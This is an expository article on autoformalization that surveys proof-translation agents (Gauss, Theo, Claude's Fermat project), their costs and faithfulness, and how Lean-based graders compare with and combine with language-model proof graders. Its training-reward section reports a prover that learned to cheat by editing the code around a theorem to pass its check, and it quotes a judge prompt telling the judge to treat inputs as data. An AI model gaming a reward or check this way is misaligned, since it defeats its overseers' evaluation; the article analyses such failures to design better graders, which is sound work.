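A grader that counts every failed translation as a wrong proof will reject correct proofs mostly in fields with little library support. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, such a grader would have passed all 25 AutoformBench proofs about high-dimensional statistics and failed 20 of the 27 about elliptic curves. With GPT-6 Astra, it would still have failed 16 of those 27. These groups are small, and their theorems may not be equally difficult. Clearer writing would probably not have helped many of the elliptic-curve proofs pass, since removing the text altogether made so little difference in the experiment with Opus 5 and Gemini.

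Systems prepared for particular solutions also handle unusual arguments less well. LeanSide, for example, could reject a correct fact from the textbook because its lemma library didn't include it, and Guo and colleagues report that this misled students into thinking the fact was false. The same bias would do more damage in research, where a new argument may be the main contribution.

Wording also affects whether a proof translates successfully. Gui and colleagues rewrote theorems and proofs in four other styles without changing their meaning, and every model's success rate changed. No style was best throughout, and ProofBridge's success rate still varied with style when it could choose among several translations. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) found similar effects when two models translated only theorem statements. In *MathAdv*, experts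 rewrote 30 problems to look different while requiring the same reasoning, and most models solved the originals substantially more often than the rewritten versions.

A short proof leaves more steps for the prover to find, so a limited prover is more likely to fail on it, although these studies do not isolate the effect of terse writing. Using such a grader to reward a model would favor long, conventional proofs in fields that Mathlib covers well.

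If a checker abstains on a correct proof that fails to translate, and a person then reads the proof, the writer gets a delayed mark instead of a wrong one. If the system discards undecided proofs, as a training pipeline might when it keeps only accepted proofs, abstention has the same effect on the writer as rejection.

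## Gauss and other agents: is the method now practical?

Many correct proofs fail to translate because Mathlib lacks the theory behind them or because the translator stops too early. Autoformalization agents can overcome both problems because they can run for hours or days, whereas a single translation is one answer from a model, perhaps followed by a few repairs. In that time an agent can write the definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks, compile them, and change its plan when something fails.

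### How an agent works

Most agents start from a blueprint, a written plan that splits the proof into definitions and lemmas and records how they depend on each other. A model called the orchestrator manages the project and gives the pieces to other models, called subagents. A model working alone tends to fill its memory with failed attempts and drift from the goal.

Theo, the agent that Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond the Library*, works roughly like this:

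1. It extracts the main theorem from a paper and lists the concepts that Mathlib lacks.
2. It defines each missing concept in Lean and tests the definition by trying to prove well-known facts about it.
3. It writes the theorem in Lean, and two different models compare this statement with the paper.
4. It breaks the proof into lemmas, and proves the theorem from the lemmas before it proves the lemmas themselves.
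5. If it can't prove a lemma, it diagnoses the failure and then splits the lemma, restates it, or returns to an earlier stage.

The tests in step 2 catch some bad definitions. If Theo had defined "even" with `3 * k`, it could still prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, but not that 2 is even. The order in step 4 saves work because attempting the theorem shows whether a lemma is strong enough to be useful. Once Theo has settled on a statement, a program rejects any proof that alters it.

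### Gauss

Math, Inc., a start-up launched in 2025, announced in September of that year that its agent Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary theorem estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the strong version puts a tighter limit on the error. The project took about three weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Lean. An earlier project on the prime number theorem, led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao, had taken about 18 months, although many of its participants were still learning Lean.

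Lean users asked the company about its methods in a public chat. Auguste Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, answered that people had written the blueprint, with a model supplying some of the informal proofs. When Gauss got stuck, it reported a likely cause, such as a wrong Lean statement, a step that was too big, or sometimes an error in the blueprint. People then rewrote the blueprint, often by adding intermediate steps. They also checked the most important Lean statements by hand. Adam Topaz, one of the users, said that most of the blueprint's lemmas would be implicit steps in an ordinary informal proof. Gauss was therefore translating a text that people had adapted to its abilities, whereas a grader has to check a proof as written.

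Another user, Jason Rute, asked what would happen if Gauss translated 1/2 < 1 as a statement about natural numbers, which would be provable but useless. Poiroux replied that mistakes like this had happened a few times. In later steps, Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemma and sometimes used it.

Gauss's next big project was sphere packing. Maryna Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional problem in 2016, and then the 24-dimensional one with four colleagues. Sidharth Hariharan, Viazovska and others had been formalizing the eight-dimensional proof since 2024. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, Gauss proved everything that remained in five days, work the team had expected to take another six months. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks. By February 2026 the whole project had about 200,000 lines of code, after Gauss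 shortened its own code from a peak of 500,000.

Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* makes the eight-dimensional result sound less dependent on other people's work than it was. It quotes Poiroux saying the company tried Viazovska's proof as a test and "suddenly, the system output the entire formalized proof". But Math, Inc. itself credits Hariharan's team with a detailed blueprint and a large body of code, including many of the definitions.

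No one had to write a blueprint for Gauss in the 24-dimensional case, a large advance on the prime number theorem project five months earlier. Poiroux told Scientific American, "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else". However, Gauss also searched the literature when necessary, and the project already contained Lean code about lattices and modular forms from the eight-dimensional case.

Hariharan's team did not know that the company was about to finish their project, and had set aside part of it for a student's thesis. Poiroux said that the company had not fully considered the consequences and would be more careful in future.

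### From weeks to days

By October 2026, individual mathematicians were formalizing research papers in a day or two. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, lists several formalizations that he and his collaborators had completed in the previous two to three weeks. The Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, which limits the size of the set of singularities in a fluid flow, took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines. A 145-page paper he wrote with Vlad Vicol took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines, and another of his papers needed more than a million lines.

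Armstrong pays for several $200-a-month subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT. A strong model orchestrates up to 12 cheaper subagents, which do most of the work. He estimates that the cheapest model gets about 80% of its work right, and smarter models fix the rest. The orchestrator freezes the Lean versions of the main theorem and key lemmas so that the subagents can't change them.

Before the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg project began, Armstrong gave the orchestrator several papers with different proofs and asked it to find the one "most convenient for formalization". This is sensible for someone who wants to verify a theorem, but a grader has to check the proof it receives, even if that proof is hard to formalize.

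Liehr and colleagues' beginner's guide, published in November 2026, includes a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper that is under 150 pages and relies on no outside results except those in Mathlib. They needed specially designed workflows when they started in February and March, but these were largely unnecessary by November. They expect much of their advice to be out of date within months.

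The largest project is Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days in August 2026. The agents followed a published exposition of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of statements and shows which ones still need proofs. Once the goal was set, people only occasionally commented on priorities, with remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

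The table compares some of these projects with two of Theo's, in which it formalized proofs from OpenAI manuscripts. A dash means no figure is known.

| Project | Source text | Time | Lines of Lean | Human help | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem (Gauss) | Blueprint written by people | 3 weeks | 25,000 | People revised the blueprint and checked statements | — |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 (Gauss) | Blueprint and unfinished Lean code | 5 days | — | People had written the blueprint and much of the code | — |
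| Sphere packing, dimension 24 (Gauss) | Research paper | 2 weeks | 120,000 | None reported beyond supplying the paper | — |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg (Armstrong) | Several papers | 48 hours | 414,000 | Setup and prompts | Part of several $200-a-month subscriptions |
| Armstrong and Vicol's paper (Armstrong) | 145-page paper | 36 hours | 270,000 | Setup and prompts | Part of several $200-a-month subscriptions |
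| Fermat's Last Theorem (Claude) | Published exposition | 11 days | 13 million | Goal statement and remarks on priorities | 6 billion output tokens |
| Unit-distance conjecture, disproof (Theo) | OpenAI manuscript | — | 14,831 | Experts checked the statement | $2,481 |
| Cycle double cover conjecture (Theo) | OpenAI manuscript | — | 5,713 | Experts checked the statement | $438 |

Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics an agent has formalized. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, about 2.5 million of the Fermat proof's lines are generated boilerplate, and about a fifth of the lines in its proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project.

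### What agents can formalize

In September 2025, Rute did not think that Gauss's approach would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs far more new definitions than the prime number theorem. Claude finished the proof 11 months later. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) concludes that autoformalization "now works at scale", which is a fair description of what agents can do with clear proofs of established theorems. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalization can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

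Coverage is still uneven across fields. Poiroux told Scientific American that Gauss could not yet formalize proofs in many areas because Lean lacked the necessary building blocks. Arnal and colleagues found that an agent's ability to build the missing theory mattered more than the field, and the Fermat project shows that an agent can build a lot of it. However, Claude proved several of the famous theorems in that project only in the special cases it needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalization of the general theorem. The next proof that uses one of those theorems might therefore need another large project.

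Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, tested an agent on 20 papers in mathematical optimization. They first built a library of background results, mostly by formalizing part of a textbook. With this library, the agent produced a complete Lean project for every paper. A grader that specialized in one field could start by building a similar library for that field.

Some kinds of results, such as those about algorithms, remain difficult to formalize even in fields with good support. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used Theo on seven papers. Two of the papers contained important results about algorithms, but the team left out the algorithms and formalized only other theorems.

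Agent-written code can also take a lot of work to maintain. When Anthropic moved the Fermat project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed, and 19% needed individual repairs. This matters less to a grader than to someone building a library, because a grader can record the verdict and keep the old version of Lean.

### What a proof costs

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues give the clearest figures for research papers. At the per-use prices that developers pay, Theo's seven papers would have cost $13,681, or almost $2,000 each. The team instead paid about $1,200 for six months of a subscription. That price reflects how AI companies sell their products more than how much computing a proof needs, and a grader with thousands of proofs would soon exceed the subscription's limits.

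Competition problems are much cheaper. Theo proved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench, for about $29 each at developer prices. That price includes finding an informal proof, so translating an existing one might cost less. Numina-Lean-Agent (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, with a budget of about $50 for most of them, but one took about $1,000.

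Whether these prices are practical depends on the purpose. A few thousand dollars is a low price for checking an important paper. Buzzard's grant is worth about £934,000, and according to Asher it is meant only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s. At $50 per million output tokens, the six billion tokens in the Fermat run would cost $300,000, not counting input. But grading 100,000 competition proofs while training a model would cost a company $2.9 million at $29 each.

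Large projects may also be getting cheaper. In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

### How much human help is left

People no longer need to write most of the Lean code. In a recent project on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a mathematician and a Lean expert worked with Numina-Lean-Agent on and off for nearly two weeks, giving hints and editing the blueprint. In Armstrong's and Anthropic's projects, people mostly chose the goal and set up the software.

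An appendix to Granville (2026), *A Sum Formula for Finite Subspaces in Function Fields*, describes another nearly independent translation. Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang gave one section of the paper to AxiomProver, an agent built by the company Axiom. They told it to assume everything was finite-dimensional and gave no further hints. AxiomProver produced a Lean version of the section's proof. In a separate task, it found a sharper form of one of the paper's inequalities.

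People still have to check what the Lean statements mean. In the *Paper2Lean* experiment, all 20 projects compiled without `sorry`, but four experts who compared them with the papers found that 21 of the 494 formalized items were unfaithful. The 95.7% faithfulness rate is far better than the small models achieved on *MathAtlas*, but a user who accepted every project that compiled would have accepted unfaithful items in seven of the 20 papers.

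Some of these errors come from a rule that lets the system add assumptions. If the agent repeatedly fails to prove an item, and its planner flags an assumption as missing, the system may add one to the statement. Bai and colleagues accept this when the rest of the paper supports the assumption, since authors often state a condition once and leave it out later. But in one case the system assumed key facts it was supposed to prove, so it produced a valid proof of a weaker theorem.

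Only the author can answer some questions about what a text means. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a test of its system on a paper by the same researchers. The system listed 94 places where it had chosen a particular reading of the text, and raised four points that the text left open, such as whether a certain constant could depend on the sample size. A grader checking a model's proof may have no author to ask, and asking the model could produce an answer that was not part of its reasoning when it wrote the proof.

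### Proofs that may be wrong

The best-known projects all began with proofs mathematicians already believed. Mathematicians have known the prime number theorem for over a century, Viazovska won a Fields Medal for her work on sphere packing, and many people have checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some of Armstrong's papers were new, but he presumably thought they were right. These projects therefore don't measure how often an agent accepts an incorrect proof.

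According to Anthropic, people submitted 621 incorrect proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem in the first year after a prize was announced in 1908. If a grader today had an agent translate those proofs into Lean and required only a valid Lean proof of the theorem, the agent could pass all 621 by importing Claude's proof.

Wiles's first attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem would make a harder test. He presented it in June 1993, and about two months into an intensive check, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that took him a year to fix. A useful grader would have to report the gap, but an agent given the 1993 version today might instead fill it with the published repair, which current models have probably seen in training.

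Many of the abilities that make agents good at formalizing correct proofs would make this worse:

- Gauss searched the literature while formalizing the 24-dimensional proof. An agent that does this with a wrong proof could find a correct one and translate that.
- Numina-Lean-Agent revises its blueprint when Lean's feedback suggests that an informal step is wrong, and it can change a false statement into a true one.
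- AxiomProver improved an inequality in a paper. An agent that can improve a correct result may also be able to rescue an incorrect one.
- Gauss, according to Scientific American, can correct minor errors in papers.

A grader can limit some of this. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues turned off internet access for their PutnamBench test so that Theo couldn't look up solutions. A grader could also freeze the statement of every step in the written proof, whereas Armstrong freezes only the theorem and the most important lemmas. But the agent would then lose much of the freedom that lets it finish so quickly, so a system that has to follow the text closely may take longer and cost more than the table shows.

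Agents have found false statements in their own work. During the Fermat run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last evening, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The reviewer had assumed that two maps must be equal if multiplying each by r gives the same result. This can fail, much as doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock on a 12-hour clock. The reviewer admitted the mistake and decided to post a correction. This shows that agents can expose mistakes when their job is to look for them, although the false lemma was one the agents had written themselves, not an error in the published proof.

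### Errors that agents have found in papers

*PaperFormalizer* takes this approach with published and unpublished papers. One agent first checks every statement and its informal proof for errors, then other agents translate the paper into Lean. The system reports a result as wrong only if it has a counterexample. It proposes repairs, and the author must approve any that would substantially change a main result.

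The developers ran the system on three of their own papers. In a paper on optimal transport, all 12 results were correct as printed. In one on neural causal models, 15 of 29 needed revision, including two minor results that the system refuted and could not repair. In the third, on estimating treatment effects in extreme conditions, five of the seven were false as printed.

One of those five was a formula for the effect of a treatment when unobserved noise is very large. Its proof assumed that treated and untreated people would still be comparable after fixing the level of noise, but the paper's assumptions did not guarantee this. The reviewing agent constructed an example in which the two groups had the same outcomes on average but behaved differently when the noise was large. In this example, the formula gave 3/2, while the true effect was 3/4. The authors accepted a repair that kept the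 formula and added the missing conditions.

This is strong evidence that an agent can find real errors, although the review in ordinary language found many of them before any Lean code was written. The final code proves all seven results in their revised form, so someone who saw only that code would have no reason to suspect that five of the originals were false. A grader therefore needs the list of repairs as much as the proof.

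Theo found an error in a combinatorics paper by Pham, published at STOC 2025, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. While trying to follow the paper's proof of a bound, it found a counterexample to a lemma the proof relied on. Lean verified the counterexample, and an expert confirmed the problem. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues stress that the bound and the main theorem may still be true.

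Theo could not find another proof of the bound, so it added the bound as an axiom and proved the rest of the theorem. A check of the axioms would reveal this, but Theo also uses axioms for results that a paper cites from earlier work, so a grader has to tell an acceptable citation from a hole in the argument. If Theo had proved the bound another way, the finished Lean proof might have contained no trace of the false lemma.

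*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) cites an example from particle physics, in which a formalization concerning the stability of the two-Higgs-doublet model found an error in the literature. To learn how many errors agents miss, researchers would have to test them on long proofs with known errors, including flawed proofs of true theorems.

### The Erdős problems

In early 2026, people began using one AI system to write proofs for open problems and another to translate them into Lean. The best-known case was problem 728 from Paul Erdős's collection of questions. On January 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal proof, and Aristotle, an agent built by the company Harmonic, translated it into Lean. Kevin Barreto operated both systems. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls it the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI on its own. According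 to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro cracks an Erdos problem on its own*, Tao described the solution as "more or less" autonomous after some initial feedback.

This is much closer to grading than the Fermat project was, because nobody knew beforehand whether GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was right. In a comment under cod1r's *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a Harmonic employee explained that Aristotle can use an informal proof as a guide. The employee wrote that Aristotle has a good chance of translating a correct proof, and that success is "a strong vote of confidence" in the original.

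A valid Lean proof is stronger evidence for the informal proof of an open problem than for that of a textbook theorem, because the informal proof probably supplied the Lean proof's main idea. But some details of the informal proof may still be wrong. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 Pro's proof had minor flaws, even though the Lean proof was valid.

Sothanaphan then wrote the readable version of the proof by translating Aristotle's Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics. As far as the translation is accurate, this version gives the argument that Lean checked, which may differ from the one GPT-5.2 Pro first wrote.

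In a later case, an amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem with a method that no one had thought to apply to that kind of question. Tao told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*) that the "raw output of ChatGPT's proof was actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. An agent could in principle work this out instead and produce a Lean proof. The original proof's grade would then depend on whether the grader wanted to reward the idea or the written argument.

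Successful cases like these are a biased sample. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdos problem* describes an early-2026 database in which only 1% to 2% of AI attempts on Erdős problems had succeeded. Tao warned that people rarely publish failures. Models have improved a lot since then, but anyone grading attempts on open problems should still expect many wrong proofs.

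## Combining translation with language-model graders

A language-model grader reads the informal proof directly, so no translator can change the argument before the check. Its main weakness is that it can accept a false claim that looks plausible. In the flawed proof about odd numbers, it may accept the claim that 4 divides k(k + 1) because it resembles the true claim that 2 divides k(k + 1). Lean's kernel would never accept the false claim, but a translator may silently correct it before the kernel checks the proof.

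A direct grader also doesn't need Mathlib, so it can read a proof in a field with little library support. It can follow an appeal to symmetry or judge whether a first-year student should have justified a step. How much it adds to a translation grader depends on its accuracy and on whether the two miss the same errors.

### How well models grade proofs

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lose a chosen number of marks. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement between graders with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The score penalizes the square of each disagreement, so a four-mark difference counts 16 times as much as a one-mark difference.

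The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. With the marking scheme, three of the four models in the detailed comparison gave an average of 1.35 to 2.24 marks too many, and the other gave 0.69 too few.

Making a grader stricter also makes it reject more correct proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that graders with prompts tuned to find errors rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a test on research-level lemmas, experts confirmed 67% to 83% of the proofs that a model judge had accepted, depending on which model wrote them. The experts reviewed only 44 proofs. When the judge checked each step separately, it tended to reject proofs over imprecisions that a human would ignore.

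Language models that grade proofs directly also miss gaps in them. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a manual review of 17 solutions on which its model verifier disagreed with GPT-5.4. The verifier was wrong about 13 of them, and in 10 cases it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. A direct grader can therefore give credit for reasoning that the writer did not supply, which is also one of a translation grader's worst faults.

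Training and better procedures help language-model graders. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports 82.4% accuracy on a human-annotated test set for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to check prose proofs. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7, making more attempts for the promising grades, and then judge which argument was fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.46, its best result with majority voting, to 0.63. The method did not improve on the best result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which stayed at 0.66.

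*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives a proof the structure of a formal one but leaves it in prose. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. In one olympiad solution, the writer showed that a set S could not contain both d and −d, and later wrongly inferred that all the nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} has the first property but not the second. The rewritten proof put the two claims side by side, and the checker found the error.

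GPT-5.5 checked 16 research-level proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors. It found 54% of the errors when it read the proofs directly and 66% when it used modules. With either method, about three quarters of its objections matched an error the referees had reported. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, looked for errors in 100 research papers that their authors later corrected. Even after eight attempts, each method missed about 40% of the known errors.

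### Aletheia and DeepSeekMath-V2

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes and checks proofs entirely in prose. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser corrects them, until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches its limit on attempts. The developers found that a model could recognize flaws it had overlooked while writing if it saw the finished solution without its intermediate reasoning. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

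Aletheia can decline to answer a problem, which makes the answers it does return more trustworthy. It returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems, and human experts gave those solutions 98.3% of the marks. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and even on those its accuracy was just over 82%.

In some of the remaining errors, the proof cites a real paper for a result that the paper does not contain. Translation into Lean might not catch these errors, because the translator may assume the cited result.

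Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0 (fundamentally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors or omitted details) or 1 (complete and rigorous). The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ the verifier's. A verifier could still earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score but reporting errors that weren't there. The team therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to rate whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

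The resulting model, which both writes and checks proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to experts who marked its highest-scoring proof for each problem. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own verification attempts. This is good evidence that repeated checks in prose can identify correct proofs. But because the experts marked only the highest-scoring proofs, the results do not show how often the verifier passes an ordinary wrong proof.

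### Model judgement inside translation

Using Lean still requires such judgements. Unless a person writes or checks the formal statement, a model usually decides whether it is faithful. If the formal proof is checked against the text, a model usually does that too. Jana and colleagues cite a benchmark called ShadowBench, on which the best agent produced Lean that compiled for 61.8% of research-level statements, but only 11.2% had the right meaning.

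Model judges can be too generous or too strict. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found a model judge more generous than Lean experts in some comparisons and stricter in others. In *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026), a model judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.603 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more specialized scoring method in the same paper reached 0.766.

Designers can limit the harm from a judge's mistakes. The prompt in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* allows the judge to answer "uncertain" when it lacks context. It also instructs the judge to treat the problem and the code as data, not as instructions. Guiding a translator with the score from Mohammad and Sheikh's probes cut its unfaithful statements by 47%, although a model still has to write the probes.

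Comparing a sentence with its Lean version should be easier than finding an unknown error in a long argument. But the judge has to make this comparison for every step, so even if it rarely makes mistakes, they add up over a long proof, as with LeanSide's false alarms.

### Do the two methods miss the same errors?

No published study appears to have run a direct grader and a whole-proof translation grader on the same set of expert-graded proofs. *Safe* and MATH-VF compared translation with direct reading, but on solutions to problems with final answers. *LeanTutor* comes closer, comparing a Lean-backed tutor with an ordinary model on the same incorrect proofs. However, it relied on human ratings of the feedback, which do not measure how often each system would reject a correct proof. Guo and colleagues give a single example in which ChatGPT explained a student's mistake at a more helpful level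 than LeanSide did.

How much it helps to combine two graders depends on how much their errors overlap. In the earlier invented batch of 600 correct and 400 wrong proofs, the stronger translator passed 98% of the correct proofs and 60% of the wrong ones. Suppose a direct grader passes 90% of the correct proofs and 20% of the wrong ones, and a proof must now pass both.

| | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
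|---|---|---|---|
| Translator alone | 588 | 240 | 71% |
| Direct grader alone | 540 | 80 | 87% |
| Both, with independent errors | 529 | 48 | 92% |
| Both, with complete overlap | 540 | 80 | 87% |

With complete overlap, every wrong proof that persuades the direct grader is also one that the translator repairs, so translation adds nothing.

*Theoria* (2026) suggests that graders with different designs may fail on different problems. It compared three graders, none of which used Lean. At least one grader made a mistake on 15 problems, but all three made a mistake on only two of those. To benefit from this, a system needs a rule for which grader to believe when they disagree.

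A grader that uses Lean will probably also miss some of the same errors as one that reads the proof directly. A reader can easily overlook a small slip in the proof of a true theorem, and a translator can easily fix it in the Lean version, so both may accept the flawed proof. The same can happen when the proof omits a step that both can readily fill in.

An experiment to settle the question could work like this:

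1. Collect several hundred proofs that experts have graded step by step, including at least 200 wrong proofs of true theorems. The 137 student proofs from LeanSide would be a start, as would the 200 model-written proofs in Hard2Verify, a benchmark that Barkallah and colleagues used.
2. Use the same model, with the same budget, as the direct grader and as the translator.
3. Repeat the translations with formal statements written by people, to separate errors in the statement from errors in the proof.
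4. Record whether each grader accepts, rejects or abstains, and whether the translator kept, repaired or left out each wrong step.
5. Count the wrong proofs that pass both graders.

In the invented example, 12% of wrong proofs would pass both graders if the graders' errors were independent, and 20% would if the errors overlapped completely. With 200 wrong proofs, the standard error would be under 3 percentage points, so the experiment could distinguish these two cases.

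### Procedures that use both

#### Translating only some proofs

The cheapest combination uses a direct grader for everything and reserves Lean for close or important cases:

1. A model grades each proof several times without seeing its earlier verdicts.
2. If the verdicts agree and little depends on the result, the system accepts them.
3. If they disagree, or the result matters a great deal, an agent translates the proof.
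4. The system rejects a proof if Lean refutes a faithfully translated step, and sends it to a person if the translation fails.

Translating only the proofs the grader is unsure about takes less work than translating all of them, and Lean can still correct the grader when it is unsure about a calculation or an inequality. Lean can't catch the grader's confident errors, because those proofs are never translated. Barkallah and colleagues cite a case in which a grader repeatedly missed the same basic mistake across a family of proofs, so agreement between runs is not enough to establish that a verdict is correct. Translating a random sample of the confident verdicts' proofs would at least give an estimate of how many of those verdicts are wrong.

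#### Translating only doubtful steps

A system can instead have the model check every step in prose, then translate only the steps the model flags as doubtful. The modules that Barkallah and colleagues use would suit this approach, because each already lists its premises and conclusion. The translator would settle the Lean statement of a flagged step before a prover tried to prove or refute it. In the proof about odd numbers, the model would only need to flag the false step, and Lean would then refute it.

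Combining a language-model grader with Lean can correct two kinds of error. The model may reject a true step because it looks unusual, and a Lean proof can show that the step is correct. It may also flag a false step with low confidence, and a Lean refutation can confirm that the step is false. The system still misses false steps that the model doesn't flag or that the translator corrects while translating them. Like other step-by-step checkers, it can also accept proofs that are unfinished or have gaps, so the model still has to read the proof as a whole.

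#### Comparing the written proof with a certified one

Lean can also certify the theorem while a language model compares the formal proof with the informal one. *Magenta* (2026) did this for its solutions to the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. After Lean and SafeVerify accepted a formal proof, a model judge compared the formal statement and proof with the original problem and informal reasoning. The judge marked the proof incomplete if it found a substantial mismatch or an informal argument with no formal counterpart. A former olympiad medallist also graded the solutions independently.

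Certification prevents the system from passing a proof of a false theorem, as long as the Lean statement is faithful to the original. Comparing the written proof with the Lean proof can also expose errors that the translation repaired. In the cubic example, a model given both proofs side by side should detect that their factorizations differ.

The judge may still overlook a small repair in thousands of lines of Lean, or mistake an incorrect written step for the correct one in the Lean version. A strict rule about mismatches also fails some correct proofs. The written proof about the trace of A² used eigenvalues, which its Lean version never mentions, so this rule would mark it incomplete. It would be better to grade the unmatched text directly, or to translate it again without changing its claims.

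### Verdicts as a training reward

The choice of grader matters even more when its verdicts are used to train the model that writes the proofs, because training reinforces whatever the grader rewards. Shao and colleagues used a common method that scores several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those above their average.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to prove a true theorem. Three are complete proofs, three are vague sketches and two contain false steps. A translator strong enough to repair all of them gives each a reward of 1. Every attempt then scores exactly the average, so the model learns nothing about rigour. A grader that passed only the complete proofs would give an average reward of 0.375, with each complete proof 0.625 above it and every other attempt 0.375 below. If training also penalized length, using the translator alone would give the sketches higher rewards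 than the complete proofs, because sketches are shorter.

Failed translations distort training in the opposite direction. If two of four correct proofs use a standard argument that translates and the other two use an unusual one that does not, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the model learns to avoid the unusual argument. Leaving undecided proofs out of the comparison avoids this penalty, but it gives the model a reason to write unclearly when it is unsure of a step, because a clear false claim can be refuted and a claim too vague to translate is not penalized.

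No published experiment appears to have trained a model to write informal proofs using verdicts from whole-proof translation. Researchers have tried several related methods:

- *JURY-RL* (2026) uses translation into Lean as part of the reward for informal reasoning, but it translates the question and the answer. A correct answer with bad reasoning can still earn the reward.
- *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards individual steps, but the model writes its proofs in Lean, so there is no translator to repair them.
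- *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label the steps of 10,634 informal proofs and trains verifiers on those labels. The verifiers then read prose without Lean. They beat verifiers trained on a well-known set of human labels on four of five benchmarks, but without a comparison with labels from a model judge, it is unclear how much of the gain came from Lean.

A model can exploit even a reward based on Lean code. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a training run whose reward checked that the Lean compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged. The model could still edit the surrounding code, and it learned to cheat. It passed the basic Lean check on 97.9% of 1,024 training problems. After the developers fixed the reward and resumed training from an earlier point, it passed on 69.8%. A pipeline that starts from prose would need the same protections, plus a check on the translation.

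Rewards from a prose grader have a better record so far. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write proofs using scores from a verifier, which gives a sound proof with omitted details 0.5 instead of 1. The model also had to assess its own proof. The reward gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the assessment a weight of 0.24, so the model earned some reward for reporting a flaw and more for fixing it.

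As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier had to improve too. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check the problems it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score as its label. If no analysis found a real problem, the proof received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

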